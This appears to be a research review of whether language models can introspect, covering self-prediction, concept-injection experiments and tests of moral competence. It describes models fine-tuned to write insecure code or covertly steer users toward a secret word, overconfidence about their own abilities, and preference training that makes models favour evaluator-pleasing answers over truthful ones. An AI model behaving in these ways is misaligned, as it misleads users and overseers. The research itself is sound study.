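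Song, Lederman and their co-authors suspected that models reporting their own temperature were only judging how strange their sentence was. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They repeated this at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

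The researchers then gave all four models each sentence and the request that had produced it, and asked them to judge the temperature. Models that had just written a sentence were no more accurate about it than the other models, and neither group did better than guessing.

A model's report of its own sampling temperature seems to come from within but depends on evidence anyone could see. This example is less informative about other internal states, because the program applies the temperature outside the network, after the network has calculated the probabilities. The network can therefore learn about the temperature only from the tokens that the program picked.

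### Predicting its own next answer

Binder and colleagues designed the most influential test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an observer can. They asked models, for example, what the second character of their response would be if they had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". For other prompts, they asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction by giving it the original prompt in a separate conversation.

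Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so both had the same evidence. If the first model relied only on that evidence, it should have no consistent advantage over the second. The table shows how often each model was right on question sets it had not seen in training, except for the last row, which comes from a separate experiment.

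| Behaviour to predict | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama, whether hints or doubts would sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

For short answers, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. A difference in general ability cannot explain this, because the advantage held in both directions. More training would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

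In a further experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, which changed its behaviour, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions of its own answers then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not merely memorised a description of how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by *self-simulation*, in which it begins to compute the answer it would give, then reports the second letter without writing the answer down. This would explain why the advantage is limited to short replies. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a reply, the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of their own film review. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way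 to a hint or to a question like "Are you sure?", as the last row of the table shows.

Even where a model has an advantage over an observer, researchers disagree about whether to call it introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but for introspection they also require the model to represent its own representations.

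### Self-knowledge or family resemblance?

A model may predict its own behaviour well because no other model resembles it as closely. Similarly, a woman might predict her twin sister's taste in music better than a stranger could, without any access to her sister's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for this similarity.

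The researchers tested 21 open models, including some nearly identical pairs that differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways. They measured it directly by taking the difference between the log probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable.

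If model A can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of model B, even when B is almost a copy of A. The researchers compared

correlation(A's answers, A's probabilities) with correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities)

on 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed. The correlations were higher for more similar models, but a model's match with itself was no better than its similarity to itself would predict. Even within a model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text and produced the same result, including for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer to steer the models towards agreement.

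This finding weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't overturn the earlier result from Binder and colleagues. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues had found little self-prediction without such training. The questions also differed. Song, Mahowald and Hu asked whether sentences were good English, which a model can answer from what it has read about grammar without using its own probabilities. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

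*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reconciles the two findings by suggesting that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learnt abstractions. This would not require any explicit awareness of how they process a prompt.

### Newer comparisons with an observer

Studies from 2026 also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations of the same answers by models from other families. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage too, although they don't reason at length before answering, so it can't come only from drawing on such reasoning.

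Two studies from August found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved substantially, but each learnt to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model's success at explaining behaviour depended at least as much on its general ability as on whether the behaviour was its own.

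*Strangers to Themselves* comes closest to the situation of a user who has a record of a model's past behaviour. Giving models their own measured history raised the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories as an outside observer, predicted the models' behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

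Much of this evidence fits the idea of self-simulation. A model that can start to compute its own one-word answer has information that an observer lacks. It cannot compute hundreds of future conversations this way, so to predict its general habits it would have to rely on the same kind of evidence as an observer. The result about explanations fits less well, because a useful explanation has to describe more than the next word.

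### Describing a habit that nobody described to it

A model may also learn something about itself during training without anyone stating it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a particular behaviour and then asked the models about that behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on open models, using three behaviours:

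- Making risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one.
- Writing insecure computer code.
- Playing a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word without saying it first.

The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, whether its code was secure, or which word it wanted the user to say. Although training had changed only a very small part of each model, the models trained on risky choices described themselves accurately in all their answers, and those trained on insecure code did so in 85%. In the word game, 66% of answers were accurate for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

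The conversation included none of these models' past choices, so they described themselves without looking back at any. But they may not have examined themselves either. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the original training text already linked unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code, so training on one made the other more likely. If a model writes as a kind of character, as Marks and colleagues propose, training it on bold bets might select a bold character, who would naturally say they like risk.

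Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding a single vector, a fixed set of numbers, to an untrained model's internal activity. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When the researchers used one behaviour's vector to elicit self-descriptions about the other, only 10 to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts, without unified awareness. An observer who had read the training examples could also have described these habits, so the experiments show accurate self-description but not privileged access.

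### Reporting what drives a decision

People usually want to know why a model gave an answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat and Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each choice involved five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker always took the option with the higher score:

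score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

Here each *a* is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and each *ω* is its weight. If Macbeth had a weight of −60 for floor area and +80 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose small flats with high ceilings.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then estimated the learnt weights from the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats and refrigerators does not explain the result.

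A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlation for the other half was about 0.75. Training also made the reports more accurate for new decisions where the models had kept their ordinary preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

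These figures are impressive, but they measure how well a model reports what it takes into account, not how it calculates. A model could correctly report that ceiling height matters most and still be wrong about how it compares two flats, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about how it added two numbers.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught a model to state the weights as a side effect. An observer could also recover the weights from enough choices, as the researchers did to check the models' answers.

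### Forecasting its own failures

A model that knew the limits of its abilities could decline work it was likely to get wrong. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success at a task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates for the tasks they could do than for those they couldn't.

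A model can distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail and still be overconfident about both. Suppose a model can solve half its tasks, and it forecasts a 90% chance of success on those and 80% on the rest. Its forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but they average 85% when the true success rate is 50%. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 2, a task is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above two-thirds. Both forecasts are above that threshold, so a model that acts on them will attempt every task and lose an average of 0.5 points per task. If it attempted only the tasks it could solve, it would gain an average of 0.5 points per task on offer.

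Barkan found much the same pattern in real models. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too optimistic. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, corrected their estimates after failing. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports systematic overconfidence on multi-step tasks.

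A model may correctly forecast its failures without self-knowledge, simply because a task looks hard. Researchers testing for privileged access would need to check whether another model could forecast the same failures equally well. Binder and colleagues mention one such comparison, on models of about GPT-3's level, with mixed but generally positive results.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to come with better self-knowledge. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, cites a study in which reasoning ability did not correlate with self-knowledge, even when models only had to estimate the difficulty of simple reading questions.

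### Is self-modelling one ability?

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, put several kinds of self-prediction into one test, Introspect-Bench. It has four tasks, and the researchers gave the models no special training for them:

- Predict a particular word in a reply, such as the fourth, without writing the reply.
- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning at length.
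- Read one of the model's own replies and identify which of five similar questions produced it.
- Write ten indirect clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model must guess it.

Models generally did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time). Naphade and colleagues conclude that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour. But in a general comparison between models, the advantage could also come from similarity. In the clue game, for example, two copies of a model share the same associations, so one can guess what the other means without either knowing anything about itself.

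Another weakness of the dilemma task is that a model might get closer to the choice it would make after reasoning just by considering the dilemma more carefully, even if it knows nothing about its own habits. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its instant answers were, which the researchers regard as proof that it has access to its longer-term behaviour. But when they examined a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

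Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on others. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting both words and ethical choices, but it identified the right question only 42% of the time, compared with 61% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Among the ten models with published scores, the average correlation between pairs of tasks was about 0.04, whereas Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 between ordinary benchmarks. Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, which left little room for differences, but excluding that game raises the average only to about 0.30.

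Ten models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but the training experiments also suggest that self-modelling is a set of fairly separate skills. Training models to predict short answers did little to improve their scores on the rest of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and the vector that made a model describe its taste for risk did little to help it describe its code. Training models to report decision weights did carry over to new decisions, but Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether it helped with anything other than weighing attributes.

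## Can a model detect its own internal states?

Researchers can check a model's description of its habits against its later behaviour. A model's report of its current internal state is harder to check, because usually nobody knows what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addresses this problem with a method he calls concept injection. He puts a known concept into a model's internal activity and asks the model whether it notices anything there.

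### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To inject the concept of bread, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Derive a vector for bread. The researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words removes what the requests have in common and leaves a vector that stands for bread.
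2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply: new activations = old activations + strength × vector.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Run control trials with the same prompt and no vector.

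The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so nobody could work out the right answer from it. But a strong enough bread vector makes a model write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before naming the concept, named the right concept and wrote coherently. Another Claude model judged the replies.

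### What Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials.

A correct report from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a researcher has injected something. If the model gives a correct report on 20% of trials with an injection and never on trials without one, the absence of a correct report lowers the chance of an injection only to about 44%.

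Injection worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. With a weak vector, the model usually reported detecting nothing. With a very strong one, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 was best at reporting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

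An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But the wording of the real question mattered a great deal. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

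### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that has learnt to call itself a neural network is accurate, but its answer may not be grounded.
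- Internality: the influence of the state doesn't pass through the model's own written output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before or while it reports it.

To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model might write "I am thinking about" and then "love", because that word has become the most likely one. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have detected anything about itself. In his experiments, Lindsey instead asks the model whether there is an injected thought, because being pushed to write "bread" doesn't by itself make a model answer "yes". He regards success as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, which he says he has not demonstrated directly.

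### Did the model mean to say that?

In another experiment, which did not mention injected thoughts, Lindsey put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the one for "bread" after the reply did not produce a similar change.

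The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and partly on whether the word suited the conversation. In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest just over halfway through the model and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey suggests that several narrow mechanisms support different kinds of report, which fits the weak correlations between self-prediction tasks in Introspect-Bench. A model that can detect injections may therefore still be unable to explain its decisions.

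### Asking after the injection is over

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a publicly available model much smaller than the leading ones. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, which included a reply they had written in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Because the injection had ended and the model had not written the reply itself, any difference in its answer had to come from the stored results of its earlier processing.

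At first, an injection barely raised the probability that the model would answer "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Injection now multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80, compared with about 1.5 before, so the document had done more than make the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of injection.

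Other models responded differently to the same document. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

With the document explaining introspection, Llama reported an injection in 97% of trials that had none. Even in the small Qwen model, asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than explaining introspection. Accuracy with the vague question reached 84% when meaningless filler text was added. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a model could answer this question just because the concept was still influencing it.

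They also converted activations from the model's intermediate layers into word probabilities, as though processing had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the final output. A model may therefore deny an injection even though its activations contain information about it, much as a model can fail to answer a false-belief question while assigning a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

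### Detecting that something happened, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger public models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in any control trial, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. They named the right concept much less often, in at most about 14% of replies for Qwen and 13% for Llama at any layer.

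When the models named a wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably have been related to it.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model first detects that something is unusual and names the concept later, because the vector keeps pushing its reply towards that concept. Three further results support this account:

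- When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply. Its correct answers came later, after about 43 words at one layer.
- When the researchers had the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, it became much better at naming the concept, but detection improved less.

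Their controls also show a problem with the detection reports. At many layers, an injected model was about as likely to say that a different model had received a thought, which it could not know, as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore focused on layers where the model reported thoughts in itself much more often than in another model. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a readiness to say yes explains some of the reports but probably not all.

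In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after finding that long prompts reduced detection even when they asked the model about itself. The prompts about another model had been longer, so length could explain much of the gap.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content. They gave their model a numbered, freshly shuffled list of nine concepts and read its top answer from an intermediate layer. Identifying one of nine concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model's activations supplied 1.05 bits with the document and 1.66 with the best prompt. The results varied greatly between concepts. With the document, the readout was "programming" in almost every trial where that was the correct answer, but also in 43%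 of all trials, and it was almost never "bread" or "cats". Lederman and Mahowald reply that these results show that the effects of the injection persist, which doesn't require the model to recognise them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

### Is detecting something unusual enough?

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection involves privileged access. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, in which the model uses a representation about another of its representations. Using internal states is not enough, because every layer of a model works on the activations of earlier layers. A model that judges a film review to be positive also uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection.

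They compare this to a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program might detect injections reliably, but it would have no more self-awareness than a thermostat. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a model monitors its own states.

Lindsey's design also leaves open what the model detects. On every injection trial, someone has altered the activations and the model is in an unusual state. On control trials, neither is true, so a model could score perfectly by responding to either one alone.

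To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call *gaslight*. They left the activations unchanged and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, could not stop thinking about it and had to mention it in every reply. They then asked the model, as before, whether a researcher had injected a thought.

Four of the five public models they tested often said yes. Gemma-3-27B said yes in 48.5% of gaslight trials and 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, nearly always said that nothing had happened, whatever the researchers did.

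This two-answer version may be unfair, since a model told to obsess about sushi might reasonably say that someone had put sushi into its mind. The researchers therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered one version of this question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
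| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model chose "injection" and "prompt" about equally often, and it chose each more often than it did after a manipulated prompt. This would be expected if the model responded to how unusual its state was but could not distinguish the causes. The other models also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation reliably.

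These experiments did not include Claude, whose activations outsiders cannot alter. Llama-3.1-70B was most accurate when the injection was at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. An injection that early may be harder to distinguish from a change in the text. The result is strong evidence that a model can succeed in the two-answer test without detecting an injection as such, but it doesn't establish how Opus 4.1 would do with three answers.

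### Tests with labels taken from hidden states

In a different kind of test, a model predicts measurements of its own activations (also called hidden states). Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". For each description, they calculated a number from the model's activations and used it to assign one of two labels. They then showed the model a series of labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. Success seems to require access to the activations, since the labels came from them.

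Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels were also predictable from the text. They trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them in context. For labels based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, these classifiers did at least as well as the model. An observer with the text and the same examples could therefore have matched the model without seeing its activations.

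Other labels came from a program trained to tell right actions from wrong ones using the activations. The model could have predicted these labels by judging the actions. When the researchers shuffled which actions were marked right or wrong before training the program, its labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

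They found the same weakness in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models had to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", was right in 49 to 57% of cases for Llama 3 70B, compared with 46 to 54% for the model itself. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learnt from 450 examples and the model from 30, but the names alone were enough to predict about as well as the model did.

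These controls remove the evidence for privileged access in the original tests, but they don't show that the models had no such access. A model might fail to find an arbitrary pattern in its activations from a few hundred examples even if it could report more natural ones. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the test might require privileged access.

### What the two sides accept

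Everyone in this dispute accepts that an injection can change a model's report about itself when the text stays the same, and that these reports are unreliable and depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Lindsey warns that even a model that correctly detects an injected thought may invent details about it, such as how it feels. Nobody claims to have demonstrated second-order monitoring, and Singh and colleagues do not claim to have shown that models lack it.

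Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "introspection". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the word for an accurate report that depends on an internal state and that a third party could not make without special access. By that definition, a simple mechanism can be enough for introspection, and they suggest "concept-specific intervention reporting" as a more exact name for their result. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers such as Lindsey define introspection by what a model can do, but they object to readers who take the word to imply a dedicated ability to inspect one's own states.

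Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also question what the gaslight condition measures. A manipulated prompt changes the model's activations too, so a model might have access to its state and misidentify only the cause. A person can likewise feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is coffee or an exam. Singh and colleagues partly agree, saying that a genuine monitor could detect a state without identifying its source. They add that passing the three-answer test would not prove second-order monitoring.

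Lederman and Mahowald think even a mechanism that ignores content could count as introspection. They compare it to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human self-reports, in which people can tell that something has happened in their minds but make up an explanation of what it was. For practical purposes, whether a model can identify the content of its internal states matters more than whether the mechanism is called introspection. A model that detected only that something was unusual could help reveal tampering, but users could not rely on it to explain its reasons for an answer.

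### Evidence from inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traces how Gemma 3 27B produces its report. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the findings, the model has "gate" features in its later layers that produce "no" by default. An injection activates earlier "evidence carrier" features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say "yes".

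Macar and colleagues also removed from the model's activations directions associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. They found no ability to detect injections in models that had only been pre-trained. Lindsey found that Claude models without post-training did no better at reporting injected thoughts than their false alarm rate would predict. Post-training therefore seems to affect both whether a model can report an injection and how readily it does so.

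The circuit explains why a model might deny an injection that its earlier layers respond to, but it does not show whether the evidence carriers represent the model's own state or only respond to unusual activity. Singh and colleagues suggest distinguishing a feature's supposed meaning from the cue that activates it. If a feature seems to detect interventions but may only respond to large activations, researchers could test it on large activations that arise naturally and on interventions that keep activations small. They could also check whether the model uses the feature for anything besides answering the question, such as expressing less confidence when its processing has gone wrong.

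## Can a model reason about a moral problem, or only give acceptable answers?

Moral dilemmas rarely have a known correct answer, unlike experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model and can check its report against the concept they chose. Thoughtful people disagree about whether to lie to a dying relative, and a model that recommends either course may have weighed the matter carefully or repeated something from its training data. Researchers first graded models' verdicts, then asked people to rate the models' moral writing, and now try to grade the reasoning itself.

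### Verdicts and ratings

Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Delphi's developers trained it on five sets of moral questions, and a later study found that Delphi's principles resembled liberal Western ones, ranking autonomy above community.

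A model like this can predict what people will say without reasoning about why. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Many people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, so the system would give that wrong answer too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, say that evaluations still focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. *Position* (2026), a review of existing benchmarks, similarly criticises researchers for checking whether a model's values match people's far more often than whether it can identify and apply the norm that fits a situation.

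In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues adapted Turing's game to moral questions and had people rate a model's moral writing. The researchers expected people to bring such questions to chatbots whether or not the systems were intelligent. Models have done well in studies of this kind. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a person's, and even to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times.

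A high rating is weak evidence of moral reasoning, because the training text contains a great deal of moral advice and a model could write a balanced, humane reply by imitating it. Post-training makes the evidence weaker still. Developers adjust the model towards replies that people prefer, so a high rating mainly shows that this training worked. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that models trained this way have started to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones.

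### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., Nature, February 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, giving morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Before a hospital lets a model help allocate organs for transplant, it needs to know how the model will behave in untested cases. Haas and colleagues think moral competence would be the best evidence of that behavior.

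Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the first, the *facsimile problem*, as the danger that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Models have probably read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions, which are new and designed so that imitation leads to the wrong answer. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father is also his child's half-brother, which could happen if his own father donated the sperm. A model that had only learnt which words go together might condemn the arrangement because the family relationships sound like incest, although no relatives have had sex. A model that responded to the relevant considerations would instead discuss consent and the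 child's interests.

The second obstacle is that moral cases have many dimensions. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose writing questions with details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. Suppose a tester asks about a lie to a spouse, then adds the party, then changes the day. To pass, a model must change its answer when the party is added and keep it when the day changes. A model that condemns every lie would fail the first part, and one that reacts to any new detail would fail the second.

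This test provides positive evidence of competence, because it checks whether the answer depends on the considerations that ought to matter. It works best with unfamiliar details. So many people have written about surprise parties that a model could know they are an exception without being able to recognise a new one.

The third obstacle is pluralism. People in different cultures and professions accept different norms, so there may be no single set of right answers to grade against. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a global effort. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with many kinds of users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. This makes competence harder to recognise, because a model that gives different answers to users in different countries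 might be respecting their norms or telling them what they want to hear.

May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. The argument about testing supports the more cautious conclusion that nobody has yet shown whether they have it.

### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five skills and test each one:

- Identify the morally relevant features of a situation.
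- Decide how important each feature is.
- Explain why each one matters.
- Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
- Recognise what further information would help.

In their first experiment, they gave six models 12 short scenarios from published datasets. They also recruited 22 people without philosophical training, who each responded to three scenarios. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and said which was better at each skill. From these choices the researchers estimated a coefficient β for each model, with people's responses set at zero:

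probability that a rater prefers the model's response to the person's = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

A coefficient of 0.33, the largest in the first experiment, means a rater would prefer the model's response about 58% of the time. Models did significantly better than people in 13 of the 30 comparisons (six models on five skills) and never significantly worse. They did best at identifying features and recognising missing information. Only one model beat people at explaining why features matter, and only one at reaching a clear conclusion.

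Kilov and colleagues then argue that these scenarios made the task much easier by including mostly morally relevant facts. Anyone who writes a moral dilemma leaves out the weather and the brand of the car, uses words like "steal" and "lie", and ends by asking what to do. In ordinary life, people have to pick the relevant facts out of everything else they notice, a skill the researchers call *moral sensitivity*.

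The second experiment used 12 new scenarios adapted from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how often raters would prefer each model's response to a non-philosopher's for identifying the relevant features.

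| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse at judging how important the features were. No model differed clearly from people in explaining why features mattered or in drawing conclusions, and Gemini did better at recognising missing information. The change, which Kilov and colleagues call a striking reversal, affected only some models and some skills.

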